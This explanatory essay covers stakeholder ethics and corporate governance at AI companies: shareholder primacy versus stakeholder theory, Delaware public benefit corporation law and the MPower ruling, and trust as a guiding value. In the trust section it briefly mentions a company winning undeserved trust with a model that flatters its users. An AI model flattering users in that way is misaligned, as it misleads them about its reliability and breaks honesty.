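# How AI companies weigh customers, workers, investors, partners and communities: stakeholder ethics and the role of trust

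## What a company owes, and to whom: the main positions

Stakeholder ethics is the part of business ethics about what a company owes to the groups its decisions help or harm. A stakeholder is anyone who affects a company's actions or is affected by them. The groups usually listed are customers, workers, investors, communities and partners (suppliers, cloud providers and other firms that work with the company). The main dispute is over how far investors' claims outrank the rest. Shareholder primacy is the view that managers should serve the owners' interests, within the law and basic ethical custom. Stakeholder theory is the view that managers owe consideration to all the groups, and not only as a means to profit.

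American law has not always favoured the owners. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) recount in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* that before 1800, more than three quarters of corporate charters went to public-service enterprises such as canal and water companies. Limited liability, which caps an owner's loss at the sum invested, was considered a privilege that only a public interest could justify. States later opened incorporation to any business, and by the 1920s most lawyers accepted that a corporation exists mainly to make profits for its shareholders. The law professor Merrick Dodd reopened the question in 1932 with an article titled "For Whom Are Corporate Managers Trustees?"

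AI companies have revived the question of what a company owes, and to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusual freedom to put other aims ahead of profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter. Their founders doubted that the profit motive could keep the technology's risks in check.

### One release, five groups

Suppose a company has trained a new AI model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for another three months. Early release brings in revenue and gives customers a better product sooner. It also raises the chance that the model will give dangerous advice or help somebody commit fraud before the company finds the problem.

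| Group | Puts in | Risks | Can it leave? | Can it sue? | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Fees, data, time spent building on the model | Errors, price rises, loss of a product they rely on | Yes, at some cost | Under contract and consumer law | No |
| Workers | Labour, skills that fit this firm | Jobs, reputation, shares not yet theirs | Yes; far easier for a sought-after researcher than for a data labeller | Under employment law | Only if they hold voting shares |
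| Investors | Capital | The money they put in | By selling, which is harder before a stock market listing | For breach of directors' duties | Usually yes |
| Partners | Computing power, data, distribution | Capacity built for one buyer | When the contract ends | Under contract | Only if they hold voting shares |
| Communities | Land, water, power, public tolerance | Pollution, higher bills, fraud, lost work | Hardly | Only for a harm the law recognises | Only in public elections |

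Communities are in the weakest position of any stakeholder because they never made an agreement with the company. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, for example, has no subscription to cancel and no contract to enforce.

One party can belong to several stakeholder groups. A researcher who owns shares in the company is both a worker and an investor, and Microsoft has been OpenAI's investor and supplier at once. Such a party may use the power it has in one role to advance its interests in another.

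The customer row also combines the buyer, the user and the people affected by the model's use. A bank may pay for a model, its clerks may use it, and a loan applicant may live with the result. The bank can cancel and the clerks can at least complain to a manager, but the applicant may not know that the model exists. So a company that satisfies its customer has not necessarily done right by the user, still less by the applicant.

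### Profit within the rules

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the best-known defence of shareholder primacy, the economist Milton Friedman argues that executives work for a company's owners and should therefore run it as the owners wish. He says the owners will generally want to make as much money as they can while keeping to law and ethical custom.

Friedman reasons that if an executive has a "social responsibility" beyond his duty to the owners, it must sometimes require him to act against their interest. He might hold down a price to help fight inflation, or cut pollution more than the law or the company's interest requires. He is then spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the workers' if wages fall. These people could have given their own money to the cause. By deciding for them, he in effect taxes them and chooses how to spend the proceeds,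 which is a job for governments, and nobody elected him to do it. He is also unlikely to do it well, because knowing how to run a company doesn't mean knowing how to cure inflation. And the people he taxes may resist, since shareholders can dismiss him and customers and workers can go elsewhere.

On Friedman's argument, a chief executive who holds back a model to protect strangers is spending other people's money if neither the law nor the company's interest requires it. But Friedman accepts that owners may want something besides profit, as the founders of a hospital or school do, and that their manager should then pursue it. He does not object to a sole proprietor who gives up income for a cause, or to a firm that improves its town to attract good staff. By his reasoning, founders and investors who agreed on a safety mission from the start could follow it.

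Friedman's position is harder to defend for people who cannot go elsewhere. Competition protects a customer who can choose among three rival models, but it does nothing for a household beside a power plant. Friedman would have that household turn to the legislature. To those who find politics too slow, he replies that they have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to get their way by undemocratic means. This is a serious point about legitimacy, but it is much less reassuring when a technology develops faster than any legislature can act.

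The law protects owners through fiduciary duty, which requires directors to act with care and loyalty for the company and its stockholders. Everyone agrees that this forbids directors to enrich themselves at the stockholders' expense. There is more disagreement about whether it also requires them to maximise the long-run value of the shares. Judges in Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, have come close to saying that it does. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a dispute over the classified-advertising site Craigslist, Chancellor William Chandler refused to accept a policy that openly sought not to maximise a for-profit company's economic value for its stockholders. Leo Strine, later the state's chief justice, concluded that directors must make stockholder welfare their sole end, within the limits of their discretion.

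Those limits are wide. Under the business judgment rule, courts decline to second-guess most decisions that directors make in good faith, so a board that delays a product for safety can nearly always defend the delay as protecting the company's reputation. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) give the example of Martin Shkreli, who used the duty to shareholders as an excuse. As head of the drug company Turing, he raised the price of the medicine Daraprim fifty-fold and cited a duty under Delaware law to maximise shareholders' returns. Hart and Zingales think he was wrong, because he could have kept the price down to protect the company's name without fear of a lawsuit. Most states also have statutes that expressly let directors consider other groups, and a company may become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance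 stockholders' returns against other interests.

### Stakeholder theory and its variants

Stakeholder theory entered management thinking as advice on strategy. In *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984), R. Edward Freeman told managers to take account of "any group or individual who can affect or is affected by" the pursuit of the organisation's purpose. Prudent managers will attend to people who have power over the company, whatever their own ethics, but the definition also includes people the company affects who may have no power at all. Covering both groups makes the theory broad, perhaps too broad to use. Bebchuk and Tallarita, for example, complain that its supporters commonly leave corporate leaders to decide who counts.

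In 1995, Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated three kinds of claim that writers on stakeholders had mixed together: descriptive claims about how companies behave, instrumental claims that treating stakeholders well improves results, and normative claims that stakeholders' interests matter for their own sake. They considered the normative claims the core of stakeholder theory.

The two views lead to different decisions when protecting outsiders would reduce profit. Suppose the extra three months of testing would spare outsiders a good deal of harm but cost the company more than it would recover through a better reputation and fewer lawsuits. A manager who values outsiders only as a means to profit would release the model, while one who values them for their own sake may wait. Bebchuk and Tallarita call the instrumental view "enlightened shareholder value" and argue that it does not differ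 from ordinary shareholder primacy. They seem to be right, since a manager who follows it would put shareholders first in every real conflict.

Blair and Stout (1999), in *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, use an economic argument to reach a stakeholder conclusion. They consider a joint project in which each participant must make investments that are worth little elsewhere, and nobody can divide the output into individual contributions. Developing an AI model fits this description well. Researchers learn the firm's own methods, a cloud company builds data centres to the firm's needs, investors supply the cash, and no one can work out how much of the revenue each of them produced. Such a team will find it hard or impossible to write a contract in advance that divides the gains. But if one member holds all the power afterwards, the others risk losing what they put in, and may decline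 to invest.

In Blair and Stout's solution, all members of the team, including shareholders, give up control to a board. They describe the board as a "mediating hierarch", a body above the team that settles its members' rival claims. On this reading, the law charges directors with advancing the collective interest of everyone who contributes to the enterprise, as Harper Ho summarises it in *Team Production & the Multinational Enterprise*.

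This view gives workers and partners a claim that does not depend on anyone's benevolence. It gives much less to people outside the team, such as the neighbour of a data centre or the pensioner whose savings were stolen, because they have made no investment in the firm that the board could protect. The board also acts as mediator, but only shareholders elect it.

### Jensen's objection

A company that accepts that every group matters must still decide what to do when their interests conflict. The economist Michael Jensen made this problem the centre of his attack on stakeholder theory, first in 2001 and then in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2002). He argued that a manager told to serve several objectives, with no rule for trading one off against another, in effect has no objective. He particularly criticised the balanced scorecard, a management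 tool that can track two dozen measures of performance, because it doesn't combine them into an overall score. If early release raises revenue and customer satisfaction but lowers safety, the scorecard records two gains and a loss. The manager can then defend either releasing early or waiting, so nobody can hold him to account for his choice.

Jensen argued that managers should study the needs of every stakeholder group, much as stakeholder theorists recommend. When those needs conflict, managers should choose whatever most increases the firm's long-run value. He called this approach enlightened value maximization.

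Robert Phillips, Freeman and Andrew Wicks answered this kind of criticism in *What Stakeholder Theory Is Not* (2003). They granted that stakeholder theory supplies no algorithm for daily decisions, but neither does shareholder primacy, since a manager told to "maximise value" still has to work out which product to launch. They also denied that their theory gives self-serving managers any special excuse. Scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Tyco had helped their case on this point. *The Shareholders vs. Stakeholders Debate*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, noted at the time that the scandals had given critics of shareholder supremacy plenty of material.

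The reply is stronger on guidance than on accountability. Long-run value is a forecast, and a manager can justify nearly any decision with some forecast. But a share price is public, so owners can hold a fall in it against the board, and stakeholder theory offers no measure as clear. Jensen's objection doesn't establish that market value is the right measure, but it does show that anyone who proposes to balance interests should state their rule in advance, so that others can tell when they have broken it.

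### Shareholders who want more than money

Hart and Zingales accept Friedman's premise that managers should serve the shareholders, but reject his conclusion that managers should therefore maximize profit. Shareholders are ordinary people, and some pay more for electric cars or free-range chicken because they care about the effects. Hart and Zingales argue that a person who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want a company she owns shares in to do the same.

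Friedman argues that a company should make money and leave its owners to give some of it away. Hart and Zingales agree when the good deed can be separated from the business, as with corporate gifts to charity, but they argue that often it cannot. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines of the type used in mass shootings, where declining to sell them may do more good than donating the profit to gun control. Publishing an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is another clear case, because the developer's owners cannot later use their dividends to recover every copy.

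They put the point in a small model. A "clean" policy earns profit π<sub>clean</sub> and harms nobody; a "dirty" one earns π<sub>dirty</sub> and does damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 (indifference) and 1 (it counts as much as her own money), and votes for the clean policy when

π<sub>clean</sub> > π<sub>dirty</sub> − λ*d*.

Suppose the clean policy earns $100, and the dirty one earns $150 but does $60 of damage to outsiders. Counting everybody, the clean policy is better, by $100 to $90. But a shareholder votes for it only if λ, the weight they give to outsiders' losses, is above 5/6. A shareholder who counts each dollar of those losses as 80 cents will vote for the dirty policy. So maximizing shareholder welfare can differ from maximizing market value and still fall well short of the general good, because outsiders' losses count only as much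 as shareholders care about them.

Takeovers may also defeat shareholders' good intentions. Suppose a clean company trades at $100, and a buyer who cares only about money offers $120, planning to run it dirty and collect $150. A small shareholder knows her decision almost certainly won't settle the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it. If the bid fails, she can buy back in at $100. If it succeeds without her, the buyer can force her out at a lower price. So she sells, and so does everyone else, including people who would have voted against the bid. Nobody has a matching reason to pay $150 for a dirty company and run it clean for $100. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift". They add that American takeover law has since closed off much of this route, and that much of the remaining pressure comes from directors who mistakenly believe the law requires them to maximise share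 value.

Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on major policies. In a later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, they observe that investors have begun to press companies for social and environmental measures that may lower market value. They acknowledge two remaining difficulties. Ethical aims are hard to measure, so a self-interested manager can hide behind them. And a company that behaves well may simply lose its market to a rival that does more harm, so its owners must ask whether they may do a bad thing because somebody else would do it anyway. Some AI developers give one answer to that question when they defend rapid release by arguing that less careful competitors would otherwise lead.

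### The promise of 2019

On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable (2019), an association of American chief executives, published a statement in which 181 of them committed to leading their companies for the benefit of customers, employees, suppliers, communities and shareholders. They promised to meet or exceed customers' expectations, pay and train employees fairly, deal ethically with suppliers, protect the environment, and generate long-term value for shareholders. Since 1997 the association's principles had held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. With the new statement, the leaders of large companies seemed to have accepted stakeholder theory.

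Those who signed Business Roundtable's *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation* (2019) did not say what they would do when their promises to different stakeholders conflicted. In an advertisement for the statement, they described stakeholders' long-term interests as inseparable and the boards' duty to shareholders as fully aligned with service to everyone else. If that were so, shareholder primacy and stakeholder theory would recommend the same conduct, and the signatories would have had no change to announce. Fortune (2020) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had endorsed the change in position but dismissed the statement as "empty words".

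Bebchuk and Tallarita tested how seriously the signatories took the pledge. They reasoned that a chief executive who expected it to change the company would have taken it to the board, as with any major decision. They wrote to 173 of the companies and got 48 clear answers. In 47 of them, the chief executive had approved the pledge without the board's approval. The response rate is low, and the companies that did not reply may differ from those that did, though it is hard to see why a firm with board approval would hide it.

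Their follow-up, *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), examines more than 600 documents covering two years at the 128 American public companies that signed the statement. Most of those companies still had governance guidelines that put shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 of them proposed steps to carry out the statement, and all 26 companies opposed the proposals. Most of the 26 said outright that signing had required no change.

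Bebchuk and Tallarita attribute this to directors' incentives. At the twenty companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board, stock made up 56% of outside directors' average pay, and none of the twenty mentioned stakeholders among its criteria for setting that pay. Shareholders elect directors, and a reputation for being friendly to shareholders helps directors win more board seats. Legal permission to weigh other interests does not seem to change much. With Kobi Kastiel, they examined more than a hundred company sales in states whose statutes give directors that permission, and found that directors had bargained for gains for shareholders and themselves, but generally not for employees, suppliers or communities.

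Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, replied that most signatories believed they already ran their companies this way, so they had no reason to ask their boards. Bebchuk and Tallarita take that as a concession that nothing was going to change. The reply is a weak defence of the announcement, but it partly defends the companies, because bylaws, guidelines and pay formulas are poor evidence of how a firm treats its staff or suppliers from day to day. Those documents would look the same whether a company had always treated both groups decently or never had.

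A better reply is that the alternative, protection by law, is often unavailable. Bebchuk and Tallarita want to protect stakeholders through labour rules, consumer protection and carbon taxes, and they fear that corporate promises will weaken demand for such measures and free managers from all scrutiny. But Hart and Zingales point out that politics often fails and that some duties are hard to write into law. It is not easy to regulate, for example, whether a company treats its workers with dignity. Where the law is missing or years away, outsiders have to rely on the conduct of the people in charge, even if that is weak protection. The evidence on incentives is then a reason to change who appoints and pays those people.

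OpenAI and Anthropic tried something of this kind when they reduced shareholders' control over their boards. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, they may have guarded against the wrong group. Researchers with scarce skills and large suppliers of computing power can withdraw what an AI company cannot replace. They also often hold a stake in its future profits, which gives them an investor's reasons to want growth. The paper calls them "superstakeholders". When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft and the company's own staff got him reinstated.

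## Rules for weighing one group's claims against another's

Most proposals for settling conflicts between stakeholders use one or more of four rules. The rules differ in whom they favour and in how much a manager has to know to apply them.

The simplest rule is to serve one group and treat the law as the limit on what the company may do to the rest. Shareholder primacy is the most common version, but a cooperative that exists for its customers follows the same rule. The manager has to forecast how each option affects the favoured group and know what the law forbids. Harm to anyone else matters only if it also hurts the favoured group, for example through lost sales or a lawsuit.

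Balancing means giving each group's gains and losses a weight, adding them up and choosing the option with the highest total. If an option *x* changes the position of group *i* by *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), and that group has weight *w*<sub>i</sub>, the manager picks the option with the largest value of

Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*).

This takes the most knowledge of the four, because the manager needs a forecast for every group, a common scale for comparing the forecasts, and a weight for each group.

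Under a priority rule, a company must meet one aim before it considers any others. OpenAI's charter sets such a rule by putting the benefit of humanity ahead of investors' returns. Managers then don't have to work out how much revenue would make up for a given loss of safety, because no amount would. But they need to know when the company has met the first aim. "Make the model safe" has no natural stopping point, so a company that took it literally might never release anything.

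A floor is a limit on what the company may do to any group, however much others would gain. To apply one, a manager must know how badly each group could fare, and relative to what baseline, but need not compare one group's gain with another's loss. Because a floor only rejects options, the manager needs another rule to choose among several that remain, or to decide what to do if none does.

### An invented example

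The example below uses invented numbers to apply the rules to the choice between releasing an AI model now and releasing it after more testing. Each number shows how much better or worse off a group would be than if the model were never released.

| Group | Release now | Release after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | +10 | +4 |
| Customers | +6 | +4 |
| Workers | +1 | +1 |
| Partners | +3 | +1 |
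| Communities | −9 | −1 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **+11** | **+9** |
| **Total, communities counted twice** | **+2** | **+8** |

A company that serves its investors releases now, by 10 to 4. So does one that serves only its customers, by 6 to 4.

Balancing with equal weights also favours releasing now, by 11 to 9, but doubling the communities' weight makes waiting win by 8 to 2. If the communities have weight *w* and everyone else has weight 1, releasing now scores 20 − 9*w* and waiting scores 10 − *w*, so waiting wins whenever *w* is above 1.25. A manager who gives the communities' losses the same weight as everyone else's will release now, and one who gives them a third more weight will wait, though both can truthfully say that they balanced everyone's interests.

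Giving communities strict priority has an odd result: the company should never release the model, because even a delayed release would do them a harm of 1, although the other four groups would together gain 10 from it. The rule becomes usable once it includes a limit, such as "first keep the harm to communities within 2". The delayed release meets that limit, and the other groups' gains then justify choosing it.

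A floor of −5 rules out releasing now, whatever the weights. This appeals to people who cannot leave or sue, because benefits to more customers cannot justify pushing them below the floor. But someone still has to set the level, and a floor of −10 would allow the early release. Someone also has to choose the baseline against which harm is measured. If the baseline assumes that a rival is about to release a similar model that will do 8 units of damage anyway, releasing now harms the communities by only 1 more unit, well within the −5 limit. A company allowed to use this baseline can justify doing nearly anything its competitors are about to do.

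### What the numbers hide

Nobody deciding on a real release would have these numbers. The −9 might stand for a one in ten chance of a loss of 90 and a nine in ten chance of no harm. The most likely result of an early release is then that no outsider suffers, and a manager who plans for that result will see a gain of 20 and no loss.

Uncertainty also makes the floor ambiguous. The early release breaks a floor of −5 if the floor applies to the average outcome, but not if it applies to the most likely one. Applying it to the worst possible outcome is too strict, because the delayed release may still carry a one in ninety chance of the same disaster and would also fail. A workable floor needs to limit the probability of a breach. For example, the company might accept no more than a 5% chance of pushing any group below −5, which would rule out the early release but allow the delayed one.

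This works less well for very small chances of very large losses. Suppose the delayed release could also cause a catastrophe in which communities lose 100,000 units. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 0.1 and hardly matters, but if it is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is 10, which exceeds the total gain of 9. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart from three months of testing when nothing of the kind has ever happened. So the decision depends on a guess, and the people guessing usually want to release. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* made fun of this in 2026 with mock risk factors for an AI company's share offering, in which management considers the collapse of civilisation acceptable for the sake of its noble mission.

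Adding up the columns also assumes that one unit means the same to everybody. Money is the obvious unit, but a pensioner who loses $1,000 suffers more than an investment fund benefits from gaining it. The manager can correct for this by giving poorer people's dollars a higher weight, but then has to say how much higher. Totals for whole groups also hide how a loss is distributed. A loss of 9 to "communities" could mean a few cents each from millions of people or the life savings of a few thousand. Only a floor that applies to each person, rather than to the group as a whole, would forbid the second case and allow the first.

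*Corporate Social Responsibility Through Shareholder Governance* says that stakeholder theorists leave the choice of weights to management. In the paper's example, a manager who owns many shares has good reason to think that the right weight for outsiders is 1 rather than 1.3, and nobody could prove the manager wrong.

### Whom managers heed

If managers choose the weights, it helps to know which groups tend to get their attention. The best-known account comes from Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*. By salience they mean the degree to which managers give priority to a group's claims, and they propose that it rises with the number of three attributes that managers believe the group to have:

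- Power is the ability to make the firm do something it would not otherwise have done, through force, money or prestige.
- Legitimacy is a general perception that what the group does is proper by society's norms.
- Urgency requires that the claim is very important to the group and that the group finds delay unacceptable.

The combinations give seven classes of stakeholder. The examples are mostly Mitchell and colleagues' own.

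| Class | Attributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Power | A dismissed employee who could sue but has not |
| Discretionary | Legitimacy | A soup kitchen that receives the firm's donations |
| Demanding | Urgency | A lone picketer who blames the firm for the end of the world |
| Dominant | Power, legitimacy | Owners and large creditors with seats on the board |
| Dependent | Legitimacy, urgency | Residents after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill |
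| Dangerous | Power, urgency | Saboteurs |
| Definitive | All three | Stockholders of IBM and General Motors in 1993, as share prices fell |

Mitchell and colleagues write that their theory of salience explains whom managers heed and is not an argument for favouring one class over another. They do not offer this table as a ranking of whose claims matter most, though they do assume that any group with at least one of the attributes belongs on a manager's list.

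One reason not to read it the other way is that power affects how much a group can harm a company that ignores it, but not how badly the company has treated the group. The Alaskan residents became far more salient to Exxon when the state government and the courts took up their cause, but the oil had already done them the same damage. Even legitimacy, in this theory, is a matter of perception, so a prejudiced society could deny it to people with a strong claim.

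The theory also covers people who have a serious claim but may not press it because they are unaware of the danger. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people living beside a nuclear plant on the verge of meltdown. The future victims of a fraud committed with an AI model are in the same position. When the company decides whether to release the model, they have no power over the company, and they aren't complaining because nothing has happened yet. If the theory is right, managers will give them the least attention when it would do the most good. A manager could use the theory as a warning, by checking which groups in the forecast stand to lose a lot and have no one to represent them in the decision.

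### Delaware's balancing rule

The public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form that both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken, is an example of balancing different groups' claims. Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law* (2026) confirmed close to 7,000 companies of this general type in the United States, but found no public list for Delaware, probably one of the main places where they incorporate.

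Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* require directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document. Practical Law (2020) gives employees, creditors, customers and suppliers as examples of the people affected. The statute's wording seems broad enough to include neighbours too.

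The statute does not set how much weight a board must give each group. In the invented example, a board could give the communities' interests single weight and release now, or double weight and wait, and it would comply either way. The public benefit stated in a company's certificate may not narrow the choice much. The blogger Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's 2021 certificate, under which the company was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Supporters of either release date could cite that purpose.

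Directors must report to stockholders at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. But the board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring them. The company does not have to publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Section 365 also protects directors by treating their duties to the company and its stockholders as satisfied if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director conflicted. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people the company affects or to the beneficiaries of its mission.

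Those people therefore cannot sue to enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 367, only stockholders with a large enough holding can, though they may pool their shares to reach the threshold:

- In an unlisted company, they need at least 2% of the outstanding shares.
- In a listed company, they need either 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Listing greatly reduces the shareholding needed to bring this kind of lawsuit against a large PBC. If an unlisted PBC is worth $500 billion, shareholders need $10 billion worth of shares to bring one. Once the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough, which many wealthy individuals and almost any pension fund could hold. A neighbour of the company's data centre who owns no shares still cannot bring such a lawsuit.

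### What happened at MPower

A Delaware court first considered how these rules apply to a change of control in a case about MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. In early 2025, MPower was short of cash and at risk of breaking the terms of its debt. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered money on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. They could convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each, while a 2021 funding round had valued the shares at $15.50. Stockholders with more than half the shares asked for a vote but did not get one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal, and stockholders with nearly 30% of the company sued.

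If MPower had been an ordinary company, its directors would have had to seek the best price for stockholders, under a doctrine named after the 1986 case *Revlon*. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook held that directors of a PBC have no such duty, because they must balance other interests against price. He left open whether courts should examine sales of PBCs more closely than ordinary business decisions, and dismissed the suit under section 365.

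The stockholders had conceded that the committee was independent. They alleged that it had not searched hard enough for a better offer, which concerned only their own financial interests. Cook reasoned that to show the directors were uninformed, the stockholders would have had to address all three interests that the directors were supposed to balance. The stockholders later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, but they had left this out of their complaint and had not asked for the company's records to support it.

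So the directors won without having to show that they had considered the students, which shows how little a board may have to prove. They may have considered them, and MPower might have failed without the money, which would not have helped its borrowers. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each interest. Such minutes can prove that directors discussed the students, but not that the discussion affected the decision.

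### The British alternative

British law names many of the same groups but puts shareholders first. Under section 172 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. In doing so they must "have regard" to the long term, employees, relationships with suppliers and customers, the community and other matters. The Act's official notes call this "enlightened shareholder value" and add that the list is not exhaustive.

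This rule requires directors to serve one group and to consider a list of factors as they do so. GC100's *Guidance on Directors' Duties* (2018) accordingly presents employees, customers and suppliers as factors that affect the company's success. In the invented example, a British board would have to consider the communities' loss of 9, but it could wait for their sake only if it believed that waiting would also be better for the company and its shareholders in the long run. The directors of a Delaware PBC could wait even if they were sure that waiting would not be.

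The difference is smaller in practice, because section 172 depends on what the director believes in good faith. Pinsent Masons' *Directors' duties* uses Malcolm Glazer's 2005 bid for Manchester United, made before the Act, to illustrate how directors are expected to think. His offer of 300p a share was generally thought fair, but the board considered his business plan and financing and held off from advising shareholders to accept. Outsiders have no better remedy in Britain than in Delaware. Southgate's *Company law and corporate governance* explains that directors owe these duties to the company, which has the right to sue.

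### A duty or only permission?

The obvious objection to Delaware's statute is that nobody outside the company can enforce the duty it creates, so directors can treat it as optional. Stockholders can sue, but they will seldom do so over the company's harsh treatment of its neighbours. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) summed up the MPower ruling by saying that directors "can and must" balance the three interests, but this obligation does very little for people who own no shares.

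On this view, everything depends on the goodwill of investors and directors. Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, doubts that this goodwill will last once serious money is at stake. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that benefiting society is too open-ended a goal for a company to design a reward for achieving it, whereas it can easily reward directors for a higher share price.

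The best reply is that permission matters when someone offers a great deal of money. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to stockholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) could have turned him down. The same freedom helps a board whose investors want an early release, since it can refuse without pretending that the delay will pay for itself.

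That is a gain, but it helps only directors who want to refuse a bid. In the company sales that Bebchuk, Tallarita and Kastiel studied, directors generally made little use of a similar freedom. Directors of PBCs may use it more, since their investors know about the mission when they buy. But if those investors alone elect the directors, a board that turns down a very high bid may soon be voted out. Anthropic has tried to address this with a separate class of shares that lets trustees with no financial stake elect part of its board.

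## The argument for trust and customer success as guiding values

Balancing stakeholders' interests requires deciding how much weight to give each, and nobody can prove that one set of weights is right. Some companies instead look for one or two values that would settle most conflicts. Trust is a popular choice, often paired with customer success. The business-software company Salesforce, for example, puts trust first and customer success second in *Our values guide every decision*. Supporters of the pairing make the ambitious claim that a company that deserves its customers' trust and helps them reach their goals will, in the long run, also do well by its workers, investors, partners and communities.

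### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The person who trusts expects the other to do something important to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Mayer and colleagues trace trust largely to three qualities that people see in the other party:

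- Ability is skill in a particular area. A developer may be good at building models that write code and poor at keeping customers' data safe, so a customer may reasonably trust it with one and not the other.
- Benevolence is a wish to do the trusting party good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A company devoted to profit at any cost does keep to a principle, but few of its customers would accept it.

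Being predictable is not enough to earn trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees know what the boss will do, so they keep bad news to themselves.

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people, which means counting on their goodwill, from merely relying on their habits, fears or interests. Kant's neighbours used his daily routine as a clock, but he would not have betrayed them by sleeping in. Shoppers may rely on a shopkeeper not to sell poisoned food because doing so would ruin his profits. They may also trust him to wish them no harm, at least, Baier adds, as long as his goodwill doesn't get in the way of higher profits. Customers of an AI company probably both rely on it and trust it, and the difference matters once safety starts to cost the company money.

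Trustworthiness means deserving trust through competence, honesty and concern for the other party. A company can win trust without deserving it, for instance with a model that flatters its users. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill calls simply having more trust a stupid aim. People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. The sensible aim is to trust those who deserve it and not others, which requires judging whether a person or company is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

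O'Neill adds that nobody can rebuild trust in themselves, because that trust comes from other people. A company can only be trustworthy and offer evidence of it that people can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which is good evidence that it believes in what it sells. An AI developer could do the same by agreeing to pay for losses its model causes, or by letting outsiders test the model and publish what they find.

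### What counts as success for a customer

Customer success means that the customer reaches its own goals with the product. Satisfaction, usage and renewal rates are easier to measure, but all three can rise while the customer does worse. For example, a law firm could like an AI model that checks contracts, use it more and renew its subscription while its contract review gets worse.

| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
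|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether the lawyers like the model | Its summaries read well but miss a clause that later costs a client money |
| Engagement | How much they use it | They have to ask three times to get a usable answer |
| Retention | Whether the firm renews | Moving to a rival would cost more than staying |
| Success | Whether the firm checks contracts more accurately or cheaply | The firm may take months to find out |

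Baier proposes that a trust relationship is morally sound if it could survive each side knowing what the other relies on. Reliance on concern for a common good or pride in doing a job well usually survives this knowledge, while reliance on fear or ignorance usually doesn't. A supplier that counts on the law firm forgetting to cancel fails the test, since the firm would cancel as soon as it learned this. The relationship could survive disclosure if the supplier instead counted on the firm getting accurate work.

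Success also depends on whose goals count. The law firm's partners may want to employ fewer junior lawyers, while the juniors want help with their work. Some customers also have goals that no company should help them reach, so customer success cannot be a company's only guide.

### The case for the two values

The argument runs as follows:

1. Buyers cannot inspect an AI system and see what it will do.
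2. No contract can cover every case that may come up.
3. Trust fills the gap that inspection and contracts leave.
4. A company that loses trust will find it costly to regain.
5. So a company that guards trust serves every group in the long run.

It is mostly true that customers can't inspect an AI model before relying on it. A buyer can try a model on its own documents, and a large buyer can run trials for months, but an individual subscriber can check much less. Even long trials cover only the cases someone thought to test, and the supplier may change the model afterwards.

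Blair and Stout describe teams whose members cannot settle everything in advance by contract. In *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*, Shleifer and Summers (1988) argue that companies make many implicit contracts instead. These are expectations that a company has encouraged but that no court would enforce. An oil-exploration contractor, for example, won't buy equipment suited to a single site unless it believes that the oil company won't squeeze its profits once it has spent the money. A business that rebuilds its software around one AI model is similarly exposed to the supplier's future prices.

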